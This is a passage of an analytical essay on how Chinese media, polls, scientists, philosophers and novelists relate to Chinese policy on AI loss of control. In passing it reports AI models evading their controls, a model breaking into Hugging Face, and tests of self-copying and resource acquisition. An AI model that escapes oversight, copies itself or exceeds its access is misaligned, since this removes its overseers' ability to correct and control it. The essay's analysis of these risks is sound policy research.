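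Many Chinese readers therefore encountered the argument about losing control of AI without the argument about beating China. In January, AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant". In September, the Global Times attacked his next essay as a "Cold War script", objecting to the part of his thinking that most earlier summaries had left out. Duff concluded in May that the Chinese state had no coherent narrative about the most advanced AI. That conclusion was harder to defend by the autumn, after Framework 3.0 and the essay in Qiushi.

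### Calmer newspapers and sarcastic users

Chinese media had treated AI more calmly in the previous decade. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present the program as no threat. Between 2015 and 2018, articles about AI on WeChat closely resembled those on the People's Daily's website, though one might expect people to challenge the official view on WeChat. Companies and government agencies dominated the 140,000 articles from the two sources, which usually discussed AI's economic potential and contained little criticism.

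The two results don't show whether Chinese opinion has darkened since then, because the 140,000 older articles covered AI in general, while Duff selected articles about warnings. Nobody has repeated the older count on WeChat articles from 2026.

Nguyen and colleagues compared 3,055 texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post. The American paper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. The South China Morning Post is a poor substitute for the mainland press because it publishes in English, but Sixth Tone, a Shanghai outlet, describes a similar contrast. American investigative reporters look for discrimination by algorithms, as ProPublica did in 2016 when it examined software that predicts criminality. American and European journalists also follow lawsuits and new regulation closely, while Chinese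 media seldom do so before officials have made a decision.

Ordinary Chinese internet users are less respectful of AI than the press is. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Bei Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions wrote about complying with the rules, while individuals expressed a range of emotions, satire above all. An older pun turns the Chinese for artificial intelligence (人工智能) into "artificial stupidity" (人工智障). *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, in the newsletter ChinAI, translates an article listing AI's blunders by a humour blogger with more than 30 million Weibo followers. This mockery shows that the public is not uniformly enthusiastic about AI, but people who think AI is stupid have little reason to fear that it will take over.

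### What the polls asked

The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 59 per cent said that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent said that such products made them nervous. Excitement was highest in China and Indonesia. Asterisk's essay *China's Last Bus*, citing the same index, reports that more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans.

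A survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found a lower Chinese figure. It asked about risks instead of drawbacks, and 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans (The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026)). The survey ran online, which in emerging economies tends to over-represent people who are young, urban and well educated. Its researchers say the differences between countries remain after they control for age and education.

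Attitudes to AI also vary among Western countries. In June 2026 Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reported that 35 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 10 per cent a positive one, while most called its impact mixed. Canadians, Australians and Britons are also more nervous and less excited than people elsewhere. Optimism has grown in continental Europe, though from a lower level than in Asia. Between 2022 and 2025 the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 10 in France and nine in China.

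None of these questions mentions extinction. The most direct Chinese evidence comes from Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, a poll of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, the country's two most prestigious. They recruited through online forums that only current students can use and paid each person between 3 and 20 yuan. They also took many of their questions from American polls, which allows a comparison:

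| Question | Chinese students, April 2024 | American adults, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought that AI causing extinction was very or somewhat likely |
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 51 to 61% for, 19 to 25% against |
| Will AI one day be more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
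| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% agreed | 55 to 82% agreed, depending on the poll |

The 27-point difference in the first row is probably an overestimate. The Americans were asked how likely they thought extinction was, while the students were asked how worried they were that AI could eventually threaten the human race. A person might think the danger is real without worrying about it. When another American pollster set a time limit of 10 or 50 years, fewer Americans expected extinction.

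The poll also compares students at elite universities with adults of all kinds, and American figures suggest that the two groups can differ widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard, reports that 70 per cent of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed when asked the same question in a 2024 survey. If elite students in China are also less worried than the general public, the Chinese public may be more worried than the 17 per cent suggests.

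Chinese survey results also vary widely. In Zeng Yi's 2021 survey, the share who saw an existential risk from strong AI was four times as high as among the students. Most of Zeng's respondents were scientists, but the wording of the question probably contributed to the difference too. It assumed that human-level AI would exist, whereas a third of the students did not think that AI would ever be more intelligent than people.

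Students surveyed by Corvino and Li ranked AI last among the most likely causes of human extinction, after nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also ranked it lowest among similar options in 2023. Yet when the students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, existential risk was the second most common choice, after surveillance and loss of privacy. They seem to think extinction would be one of the worst things AI could cause, but not a very likely one.

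### Who warns, and in what images

In the United States, some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the people building it. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier". Campaigners are vocal too. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, Yaqiu Wang (2026) lists labour groups that fight workplace monitoring, environmental activists who oppose data centres, and parents who have sued companies over their children's suicides.

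In China, professors and the Party press give most of the public warnings about AI, and company founders say little. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, always says he builds humanoid robots because it makes money. Yaqiu Wang thinks founders learned this caution from what happened to others. Jack Ma of the online retailer Alibaba largely disappeared from public view after criticising financial regulators, and authorities barred executives of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while investigating its sale to Meta. The newsletter essay *Mandate of AI* argues that the industry defines the future in Silicon Valley, while the state does so in China.

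American and Chinese warnings therefore deserve skepticism for different reasons. An American executive who says AI could end humanity is also advertising how powerful the company's products are, and may want rules that suit the company better than its rivals. A Chinese academician has no product to advertise but may be repeating the official line. Warnings from either country are most credible when they go against the speaker's interests.

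The two debates share many images. In Shanghai in 2025, Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub, as Jiang Xiaoyuan had eight years earlier. Bostrom's paperclip maker appeared on a Party website in 2026. Zeng Yi's ants resemble Hawking's example of an engineer who does not hate ants but floods an anthill to build a dam.

Some comparisons are more typical of one side. American writers often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Bernie Sanders's panel in April 2026 led to a widely republished Chinese commentary that stressed his idea of a treaty like the nuclear agreements of the Cold War. Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi compared AI to a fast horse. The nuclear comparison favours limiting AI, while the horse comparison favours training it to obey. Neither fits AI perfectly, because a bomb has no goals of its own and a horse cannot quickly produce a more intelligent successor.

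### A slowdown, and whom to trust with it

A majority of Americans in the 2023 polls supported a six-month pause, while the Chinese students narrowly opposed one. Zeng's Center for Long-Term AI got similar results when it asked other Chinese respondents a more detailed question. Corvino and Li report that 27 per cent wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a further 6 per cent wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91 per cent of the centre's respondents thought that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. The Chinese public may therefore want strict rules without wanting development to stop, which is close to the government's position.

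The US government is much closer to the Chinese government on this question than American voters are, since neither government welcomed Amodei's proposed slowdown. The comparison of policy texts by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, therefore looks dated. It contrasts Western documents that present AI as a risk, such as the 2022 American AI Bill of Rights and the European Union's AI Act, with China's 2017 plan, which presents AI as a national mission. The contrast was fair when officials wrote those texts, but China's 2026 Framework contains more about losing control of AI than Trump has said in favour of guardrails.

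Only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with an average of 54 per cent. Yet 41 per cent think that federal regulation won't go far enough, and only 27 per cent think it will go too far, according to Stanford HAI. This combination of distrust and demand for regulation helps to explain why American campaigners turn to courts and outside auditors.

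Chinese respondents appear to trust the state more than Western respondents do. Some parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because the government would not permit harmful ones. In a study of Chinese recommendations for governing AI, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, cultural elites writing on WeChat emphasised the government's role more, while ordinary Zhihu users emphasised individual responsibility more and had less faith in companies to regulate themselves. But trust in government is the attitude that Chinese respondents have most reason to exaggerate. Corvino and Li kept their survey anonymous but needed students' WeChat IDs to pay them, and they acknowledge that the strong support for regulation matches what the government wants to hear.

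About 61 per cent of the students disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China.

### Western versions of Chinese positions

Almost every Chinese position on AI catastrophe has a Western counterpart. Zeng and Andrew Yao make mostly the same argument as Hinton and Bostrom. Yang Jianlei's claim that AI is only a production tool resembles Yann LeCun's dismissal of takeover fears. Zhao Tingyang wants a world authority to limit dangerous technology, and Bostrom has similarly argued that humanity might survive some inventions only with much stronger global governance.

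Liu Cixin's idea that AI could succeed humanity also has older Western precedents. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book with that title. He later wrote that humans should give these machines every advantage and bow out when humans have nothing more to contribute. In 2023 Richard Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in "AI Succession", a talk for WAIC in Shanghai, that succession is inevitable and that people should prepare for it instead of resisting. Musk has said that he quarrelled with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

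The Western and Chinese versions rest on different reasons. Liu thinks that people need a successor because they cannot reach the stars, but he leaves open why the machines would care about human civilisation. Moravec's comparison of people and machines to parents and children suggests an answer, since children usually keep something of what their parents taught them. But parents and children belong to the same species and need each other for years, and a machine that teaches itself might have no such bond with people. Sutton argues that succession is inevitable, which is the weakest of the three arguments because something people cannot prevent may still be bad, and they may be able to delay it.

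Liu also differs from these Western authors in being a novelist who does not develop AI. Moravec and Sutton are engineers who have worked on the technology they want to succeed people, and Page ran a company that developed it. No leading Chinese developer is known to have endorsed Liu's view, but they are so quiet that this is weak evidence of what they believe.

### Does tradition make people less afraid?

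Bing Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, offers the best-known cultural explanation for China's calm. Song directs the Berggruen Institute's China centre and argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism have led to less panic about existential risk than in the West, for three reasons:

1. None of these traditions places people above the rest of the universe. Classical Chinese thought sets humans between heaven and earth, and Buddhism treats all sentient beings as equal. Daoism is full of immortals, so a digital being that surpasses people could be one more kind of superior being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars consider treating AI as a companion or friend.
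2. The *I Ching* (Book of Changes), a classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists, teaches that everything constantly changes. A person who accepts this is less likely to see an uncertain future as a problem that needs correcting.
3. All three traditions expect people to improve themselves. The danger then lies mainly in human greed and rivalry, and people need to become more ethical before they can build ethical machines.

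Cassauwers suggests in *How Confucianism could put fear about Artificial Intelligence to bed* that Christian ideas of the apocalypse and a sharp division between body and soul may lie behind the West's obsession with technological doom.

Song qualifies the argument more than people who repeat it do. Many Chinese philosophers worry about the loss of human autonomy and meaning. Confucians are the most alarmed, because robots that care for the old threaten the family duties at the centre of their ethics. Human-centred thinking is also common in rapidly industrialising China, and since AI isn't natural, the ideal of unity with nature can be a reason to restrain it. Song adds that many Chinese philosophers are not convinced that machines will become more intelligent than people, which is a reason for calm in any culture and doesn't depend on Daoist beliefs about immortals.

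Chinese traditions can support either fear of new technology or enthusiasm for it. *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a book on Chinese AI excerpted in Big Think (2025), notes that the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism, warns against "clever machines". But the Mohists, an ancient school sympathetic to craftsmen, defended invention against Confucians who preferred to pass on what they had received, and Buddhists were among the first users of printing. Europeans had similarly mixed reactions to photography and steam engines when they were new. The excerpt also warns that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business and geopolitical interests.

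Tradition has also influenced Chinese views of AI in different ways. Zhao Tingyang drew on Confucius to express his fear for humanity's future, while Liu's hope of expanding across the universe owes little to the ideal of living in harmony with nature.

International polls are stronger evidence against the cultural explanation. Indonesia, where most people are Muslim, was as excited about AI as China in the Ipsos survey. Malaysia, also mostly Muslim, was among the most optimistic countries, and over 80 per cent of employees in Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates told the Melbourne researchers that they regularly use AI at work. Daoism cannot explain these results. Nor can it explain why Chinese optimism rose by nine points in three years, since traditions thousands of years old hardly changed in that time. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives*, a workshop report, argues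 that Confucian and Daoist ideas remain "sticky" after 150 years of imported thought. That may be true of how philosophers write about AI, the subject Song knows best, but there is no good evidence that these ideas determine what the public fears.

### Growth, the fear of falling behind, and silence

Economic growth explains the international pattern better. Many people in China have seen technology improve their lives within a generation. The New York Times recounts a story from the writer Afra Wang's newsletter about a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly over her flat. People in Indonesia or Nigeria have also seen rapid change, while many in the richest countries do not remember comparable change.

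Asterisk argues that the same history left people afraid. By the end of 1999 over 24 million workers in China's state sector had lost their jobs, many of them in the north-east, where a job in a state factory had also provided housing, medical care and schools. The government and much of society treated the upheaval as inevitable and blamed individuals who failed to adapt. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards each new opportunity because there may never be another. People once rushed to learn English. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have an AI agent called OpenClaw installed on their phones.

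On this account, a person who tells a pollster that AI has more benefits than drawbacks may be excited, or may believe that AI is coming anyway and that missing it would be dangerous. Asterisk cites figures of 95 per cent for Chinese people's willingness to accept AI and 49 per cent for the belief that it will replace jobs. Few survey questions can separate enthusiasm from anxiety. A poll comparing the north-east, where factories closed, with the Pearl River Delta, which grew rich over the same period, would help. If good experiences explain optimism, people in the north-east should be gloomier, but if fear of missing out explains it, they might give equally positive answers.

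openDemocracy's *China’s AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind* finds the same fear at the level of the nation. Chinese people remember the "century of humiliation" by foreign powers and see companies like DeepSeek and Huawei as defenders of the country. Lin Longnian gave that reason in Shanghai in 2017 for not stopping research on conscious machines. This fear may explain opposition to a slowdown better than it explains a lack of concern about extinction.

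Yaqiu Wang thinks the Chinese debate about AI is quiet because the state controls it, rather than because the public agrees. Independent unions are illegal, and the authorities have dismantled most groups that might turn private worries into public pressure. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that data surveillance and a proposed national cyber ID would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. Censors have also removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, according to The New York Times. State media have compared taxi drivers who worry about their jobs to the Luddites.

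The anonymous student survey supports Wang's argument about surveillance. Students chose surveillance or loss of privacy as the most concerning AI risk more often than any other, although hardly anyone in China can campaign against surveillance in public. Their private opinions were evidently more critical than the public debate.

The same survey weakens the case that censorship also explains the low fear of extinction. Students who were willing to name surveillance had no obvious reason to hide a fear of superintelligence, which the People's Daily has itself discussed, and most of them did not report one. Half of the students doubted or were unsure that AI would ever be more intelligent than people, so many may have seen no reason to fear superintelligence. They gave those answers in April 2024, before DeepSeek's success in 2025 and OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, and no comparable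 Chinese poll has included the question since.

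## Did writers and intellectuals influence Chinese policy?

People outside the Chinese government cannot trace whether a poll result or an internet joke reached regulators. The ideas of individual scientists and writers are easier to trace, because they publish under their own names and some of them advise the state. But similarities between their writing and what officials later wrote are not enough to show influence.

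Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, uses the term "reverse engineering" for working backwards from the text of a finished regulation. The direction matters, because anyone who starts with a warning from 2015 and looks forward will sooner or later find an official text that resembles it. Five kinds of evidence would support a claim of influence:

1. **Order.** The person expressed the idea before it appeared in an official text.
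2. **Wording.** Distinctive phrases reappear in the text. Common phrases prove little.
3. **People.** The person, or a close colleague, also advised on the text or helped write it.
4. **Testimony.** An official or a drafter credits the person.
5. **Rival causes.** Other explanations account for the text less well.

One Chinese case meets most of these conditions, though it doesn't concern catastrophe. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu published an investigation into how the algorithms of two delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, pushed couriers to speed and run red lights. It had more than three million views on Weibo within a month, according to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022). In July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms not to set delivery times by the "strictest algorithm", and addressed low pay and missing insurance,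 which the article had described. A month later the Cyberspace Administration's draft rules on recommendation algorithms included a provision on workers' pay and rest. An employee at one of the companies confirmed that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority for its engineers.

The journalists' timing was lucky. The government was turning against the big internet companies, and Sheehan and Du think the same article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier. Officials already wanted the regulation because the news app Toutiao had weakened the Party's power to choose which stories people read, and outsiders got one provision added to it.

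### Scientists

The clause on keeping AI under human control is the best candidate for a scientific idea that reached China's top leadership. Xue Lan's expert committee wrote it in 2021, and Xi Jinping repeated its wording in October 2023. The timing, the wording and the people involved are all consistent with influence. But the phrase was not very distinctive, since diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons had talked about "meaningful human control" for years. Chinese diplomats were also already worried about losing control of AI. On 18 July 2023, at the Security Council meeting where Zeng Yi warned of extinction, Ambassador Zhang Jun said that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI. Officials in Beijing had presumably approved Zhang's speech before Zeng spoke, and the International Dialogues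 on AI Safety (IDAIS) did not begin until three months later.

Gao Wen's 2018 lecture to the Politburo is weaker evidence of influence than it appears, because Gao published the paper on catastrophic risk only in 2021. According to Sheehan, Gao still described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in 2024. Zheng Nanning also lectured the Politburo first and gave a public warning three months later, so neither case follows the order that influence would require.

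The passage on loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 is more specific evidence of possible influence. It mentions self-copying and the pursuit of power, which were both on a list of red lines that the IDAIS scientists had shown officials in Beijing six months earlier. However, the drafters could have found the same ideas abroad. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that outside evaluators had tested whether its GPT-4 model could copy itself and acquire resources. The Framework also mentions acquiring resources, but the red lines do not.

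Of the ideas in the passage, self-awareness has the clearest Chinese precedents. Zhou Zhihua and Zhao Tingyang had both treated consciousness as a source of danger, as had Gao's paper, while most Western safety researchers left it out of their accounts of AI risk.

The next version of the Framework, in 2025, introduced the principle of "preventing loss of control". Ten months later Xi told WAIC that people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Like the human control clause, the idea moved from an expert document to a leader's speech. But the Cyberspace Administration supervised the drafting, so an official may have suggested the principle.

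The overlap of people is the scientists' best evidence:

| | Public warnings | Tie to CnAISDA | Tie to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | Signed three IDAIS statements | Among its leaders | State Council counsellor; chairs the national expert committee on AI governance |
| Andrew Yao | Signed all five IDAIS statements | Among its leaders | Received a letter of praise from Xi |
| Zeng Yi | Warned the UN of extinction | Among its leaders | Sits on Xue's committee; runs Beijing's city institute |
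| Fu Ying | Signed three IDAIS statements | Announced its launch | Former vice foreign minister |
| Zhou Bowen | Says safety lags behind capability | Directs a member laboratory | The laboratory is state-backed |
| Gao Wen | Co-wrote the 2021 paper | None known | Lectured the Politburo; sits on advisory bodies |

Xue is the best placed to carry ideas between foreign experts and the Chinese government. Schwarzman College, which Xue heads at Tsinghua, lists Xue as a State Council counsellor, a fellow of the Brookings Institution in Washington and a part-time professor at Carnegie Mellon. State Council counsellors can send advice directly to the government. Xue, Yao and Zhou also sat with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark on the steering committee for a 2026 report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *Singapore Consensus 2026*).

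The evidence of influence is much weaker for the Frameworks themselves. Sheehan and Singer name only two contributors to the 2025 version, Alibaba and Huawei, and no individual scientists. Wang Yingchun, from Zhou's laboratory, published an explanation of that version on the regulator's website. Wang may have helped draft it, or the regulator may have asked for a favourable commentary afterwards.

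Scientists had a clearer influence on what companies promised. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. On 26 July 2025, at a CnAISDA session at WAIC, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) presented a new version with Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an institute under the industry ministry, all CnAISDA members. A centre director from the state planning commission and Shanghai's executive vice-mayor spoke at the session. CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), which is still voluntary, adds a commitment to guard against risks from frontier AI. The people who had warned about those risks worked in some of the same institutions, and the new version came within six months of CnAISDA's launch.

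Outside observers disagree about how far this influence goes. Singer and colleagues think Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after the launch of the CnAISDA group, suggests the group may be influencing the leadership. But his call for early warning and emergency response was not new. Zhang Jun had asked for risk warning and response mechanisms in 2023, and the Third Plenum had used similar words about biosecurity in 2024, so the wording is weak evidence of who advised Xi.

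Geopolitechs is more sceptical, judging that many academic discussions of AI governance "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". But the same article describes the first Framework as the result of consultation across the AI community. Both can be true if experts help write guidance but have much less say over law. Geopolitechs also expects the new World AI Cooperation Organization to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad.

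Scientists probably influenced non-binding texts, especially the human control clause and the companies' commitments. There is weak evidence that they changed the leadership's mind, and none that their fear of extinction led to a binding rule.

### Philosophers and historians

Zhao Tingyang and Jiang Xiaoyuan were early enough to have influenced policy, but little of what they proposed appeared in it. The State Council's national AI plan, dated 8 July 2017, set a date for China to lead the world in AI. On the same day in Shanghai, Jiang compared AI to a tiger cub. He wanted people to decide whether to keep the tiger before raising it.

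Zhao works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which belongs to the state, and so had a channel to officials. The self-destruct device in Zhao's 2018 essay resembles the "circuit breakers" in the 2025 Framework. But Zhao's device would destroy an AI that modified its own program, whereas the Framework's circuit breakers are meant for extreme situations in general. Engineers have also used circuit breakers in power grids for more than a century, so the drafters did not need to get the idea from Zhao. Zhao's political remedy, a world authority over technology, conflicts with the official insistence that states should not interfere in one another's systems.

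Wang Yanyu, who works on the history of science, called in 2020 for red lines on research, an accident register and forecasts of danger. Officials now use all three ideas in some form. The term "red line" is weak evidence of Wang's influence, because Chinese officials have long used it for limits of every kind, such as the minimum area of farmland. Wang's more distinctive proposal was to enforce the red lines by withdrawing funds or prosecuting researchers, but officials have not adopted it for loss of control over AI.

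Philosophers do contribute to expert reports. Duan Weiwen (段伟文), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, which Zeng Yi's group helped write. The conference grew out of China's official internet gathering in Wuzhen. Duan's participation shows that officials and their advisers want philosophers involved, but not which parts of the report came from philosophers. The evidence that philosophers influence policy is weak, though it may be stronger for general AI ethics, such as privacy and fairness, than for AI catastrophe.

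### Novelists

Some novelists have held positions in institutions that matter to AI or to the state. Hao Jingfang was a researcher at the China Development Research Foundation, a think tank founded by a research centre under the State Council. The foundation studies the economy, poverty and children's development. She was also a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China centre in 2019 and 2020 and chaired its seminar on AI in Chinese fiction. In early 2022 SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for face recognition, made Liu Cixin head of a new science fiction research centre. Chen Qiufan holds office in the state-backed Writers Association.

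None of these posts is known to have involved AI risk policy. Hao comes close to combining her two subjects in "Folding Beijing", where the government refuses to automate waste collection because the workers would lose their jobs. Chinese officials have since become much more worried about AI and unemployment. But Sheehan describes fears shared by ordinary people, policy experts and officials, and officials could have noticed them without reading the story. SenseTime had commercial reasons to hire Liu, the country's most famous science fiction writer, regardless of his views on superintelligence.

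The order of events is also evidence against Liu's influence. The idea that AI could inherit the Earth's civilisation reached the People's Daily in October 2026, after all three Frameworks, and it contradicts the official position that people must stay in control. In the summer of 2026, a commentator on a Party website used Bostrom's paperclip maker to explain loss of control, although far more Chinese readers would have recognised MOSS from *The Wandering Earth 2*, which illustrates much the same point.

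There is no good evidence that Chinese novelists influenced policy on AI catastrophe. Novels could have had a gradual effect by making officials and engineers more ready to imagine a hostile machine, and Logogram points out that Chinese AI researchers have read science fiction. Such an effect is plausible, but no document could confirm it, and the same officials have also seen *The Terminator*, which could have had the same effect. The state has had more influence on the novelists, by sponsoring the genre and inviting its authors to promote science.

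### The technology press

The couriers' case shows that the Chinese press can change a rule, but it has not done so for AI catastrophe. Renwu had dozens of interviews and injured workers to write about, and the government already wanted to restrain the two companies involved. A journalist writing about superintelligence has no victims to interview, and the government wants the AI companies to succeed. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy advisers discussing AI still use the old Party phrase "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

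Translators may have supplied some vocabulary. Qiushi's term for an intelligence explosion had appeared nine years earlier in the 2017 translation of Stephen Hawking's speech, though other writers may have coined or spread it independently. The WeChat accounts that now summarise Western essays on superintelligence may also reach policy staff, but nobody has shown that an official acted on anything they published.

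Sheehan's study of state media suggests also checking the timing of coverage, which sometimes comes before a rule and prepares the ground for it, and sometimes comes after a decision and explains it. State media were writing about recommendation algorithms years before the regulation. On loss of control, most of the prominent Party articles of 2026 came after a decision. Zhong Yan's commentary appeared a week after Xi's speech, and the Qiushi essay two months after the third Framework. The main exception is the People's Daily interview of January 2026, whose content came from a scientist, Zeng Yi. The press probably helped ideas circulate, but the evidence that it changed any policy on catastrophe is weak.

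### Other causes

Western research and summits are the most obvious alternative to Chinese scientists as an explanation for policy, but the two overlap. The Chinese scientists who warned about AI often had to read, sign or translate Western arguments before they could introduce them in China. Zhou Bowen's rule that safety should keep pace with capability came soon after METR, an American evaluation group, published a similar graph, as Logogram notes. The scientists still contributed by choosing which foreign ideas to adopt and backing them in China. Foreign ideas also reached officials directly. Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in July 2025, according to Concordia AI, and Chinese regulators study foreign laws themselves.

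Incidents with real models explain the latest documents better than any warning does. Jiang reports that the 2025 Framework's drafters said they revised it because progress had been unexpectedly fast. The 2026 version's drafters cited models that had evaded their controls. Incidents can't explain the 2021 clause, because no model had done anything like that by then. They may also have increased the scientists' influence, since a warning is easier to act on once an example exists. Officials would still have needed experts to tell them which incidents mattered.

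Rivalry with the United States gave the government a reason to support CnAISDA, which secured China a place in talks among safety institutes, but it also gave every ministry a reason to avoid burdening Chinese developers. The swings between control and growth that Singer and Sheehan describe are more useful for explaining when officials listened than which ideas they heard.

The Party's wish for control probably mattered most for how well the idea was received. The word "controllable" was in the 2017 plan before Chinese scientists had said much to officials about superintelligence. Officials adopted the warning that AI could escape human control, which matched a fear the Party already had in other forms. They did not adopt the warning that companies should stop training large models, which would have required the Party to give something up, though the same scientists sometimes gave both warnings.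 But the Party's interest in control doesn't explain why its committees chose self-copying and power-seeking as examples, which came from people who follow AI research.

### From the state to the intellectuals

The state also influences writers and intellectuals, which makes their presence on state committees harder to interpret. An adviser who warns about loss of control and sits on a state committee may have brought the idea to the committee or learned there what was useful to say. In 2019 Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles that called for AI to be safe and controllable, two years after the State Council had used those words.

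Universities are part of the same system. According to Singer and colleagues, their presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. When Fu announced CnAISDA in the South China Morning Post, Fu warned about risks from future AI, but also argued that open-source models are easier to check for problems. Bengio had warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. Fu may well believe the open-source argument, which has some merit, but it also suits Chinese companies, which include many of the leading open-source developers.

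The couriers' case shows the limits of what the government tolerated. Officials let Renwu criticise the platforms and then acted on the criticism, but police detained couriers who tried to organise strikes. Earlier in 2020 censors had removed the same magazine's interview with a coronavirus whistleblower. A writer could expose a problem that the government was ready to solve, but people who organised around it risked arrest. An AI scientist who asks for better testing is in the writer's position, while anyone who tried to organise a public campaign against a Chinese laboratory would face the same risk as the couriers. No such campaign is known.

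These limits probably shaped the content of the warnings. Chinese scientists have signed international calls for a pause and for mandatory audits, but the text that CnAISDA's founders presented in Paris included neither. Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter in 2023, but two years later he recommended strengthening defences rather than limiting AI's capabilities, which is close to the official preference for governance without a slowdown. He may have found the second argument more convincing. When the government has a settled position, outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has changed their mind or is adapting to their audience.

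Fiction writers face a weaker form of the same pressure, partly because they lack influence on policy. They can write about machines that rule contented people, and have done so. They don't need to persuade a ministry, and the state has little reason to care whether a story set in 2300 agrees with a technical standard.

### The missing records

Much of the uncertainty comes from documents that the government has not published. The texts of Gao's and Zheng's lectures to the Politburo would show whether either mentioned loss of control. Xue's advice to the State Council, if it dealt with AI, would show what the best-placed scientist asked for. Successive drafts of the Frameworks, with each institution's comments, would show who proposed the passage on self-copying and who added the mention of self-awareness.

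Interviews could fill some of the gaps. Singer and colleagues relied on them for their history of CnAISDA, but nobody has published a comparable history of the Frameworks. Mid-level officials and standards engineers would be the most useful people to interview, since Sheehan found that people at that level, not Xi, did most of the work on China's early AI rules. Their accounts would need checking against dated drafts, because experts have reason to exaggerate their role and officials to credit the leadership.

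An AI law may provide a better test of experts' influence. By October 2026 Chinese experts had produced drafts of one, which Concordia AI covered that month. If the legislature takes up the subject, researchers will be able to compare the experts' drafts with the official bill clause by clause. They could then see whether any duty to prevent loss of control of AI came from the experts, and whether it remained after the ministries and companies affected by it had weighed in.
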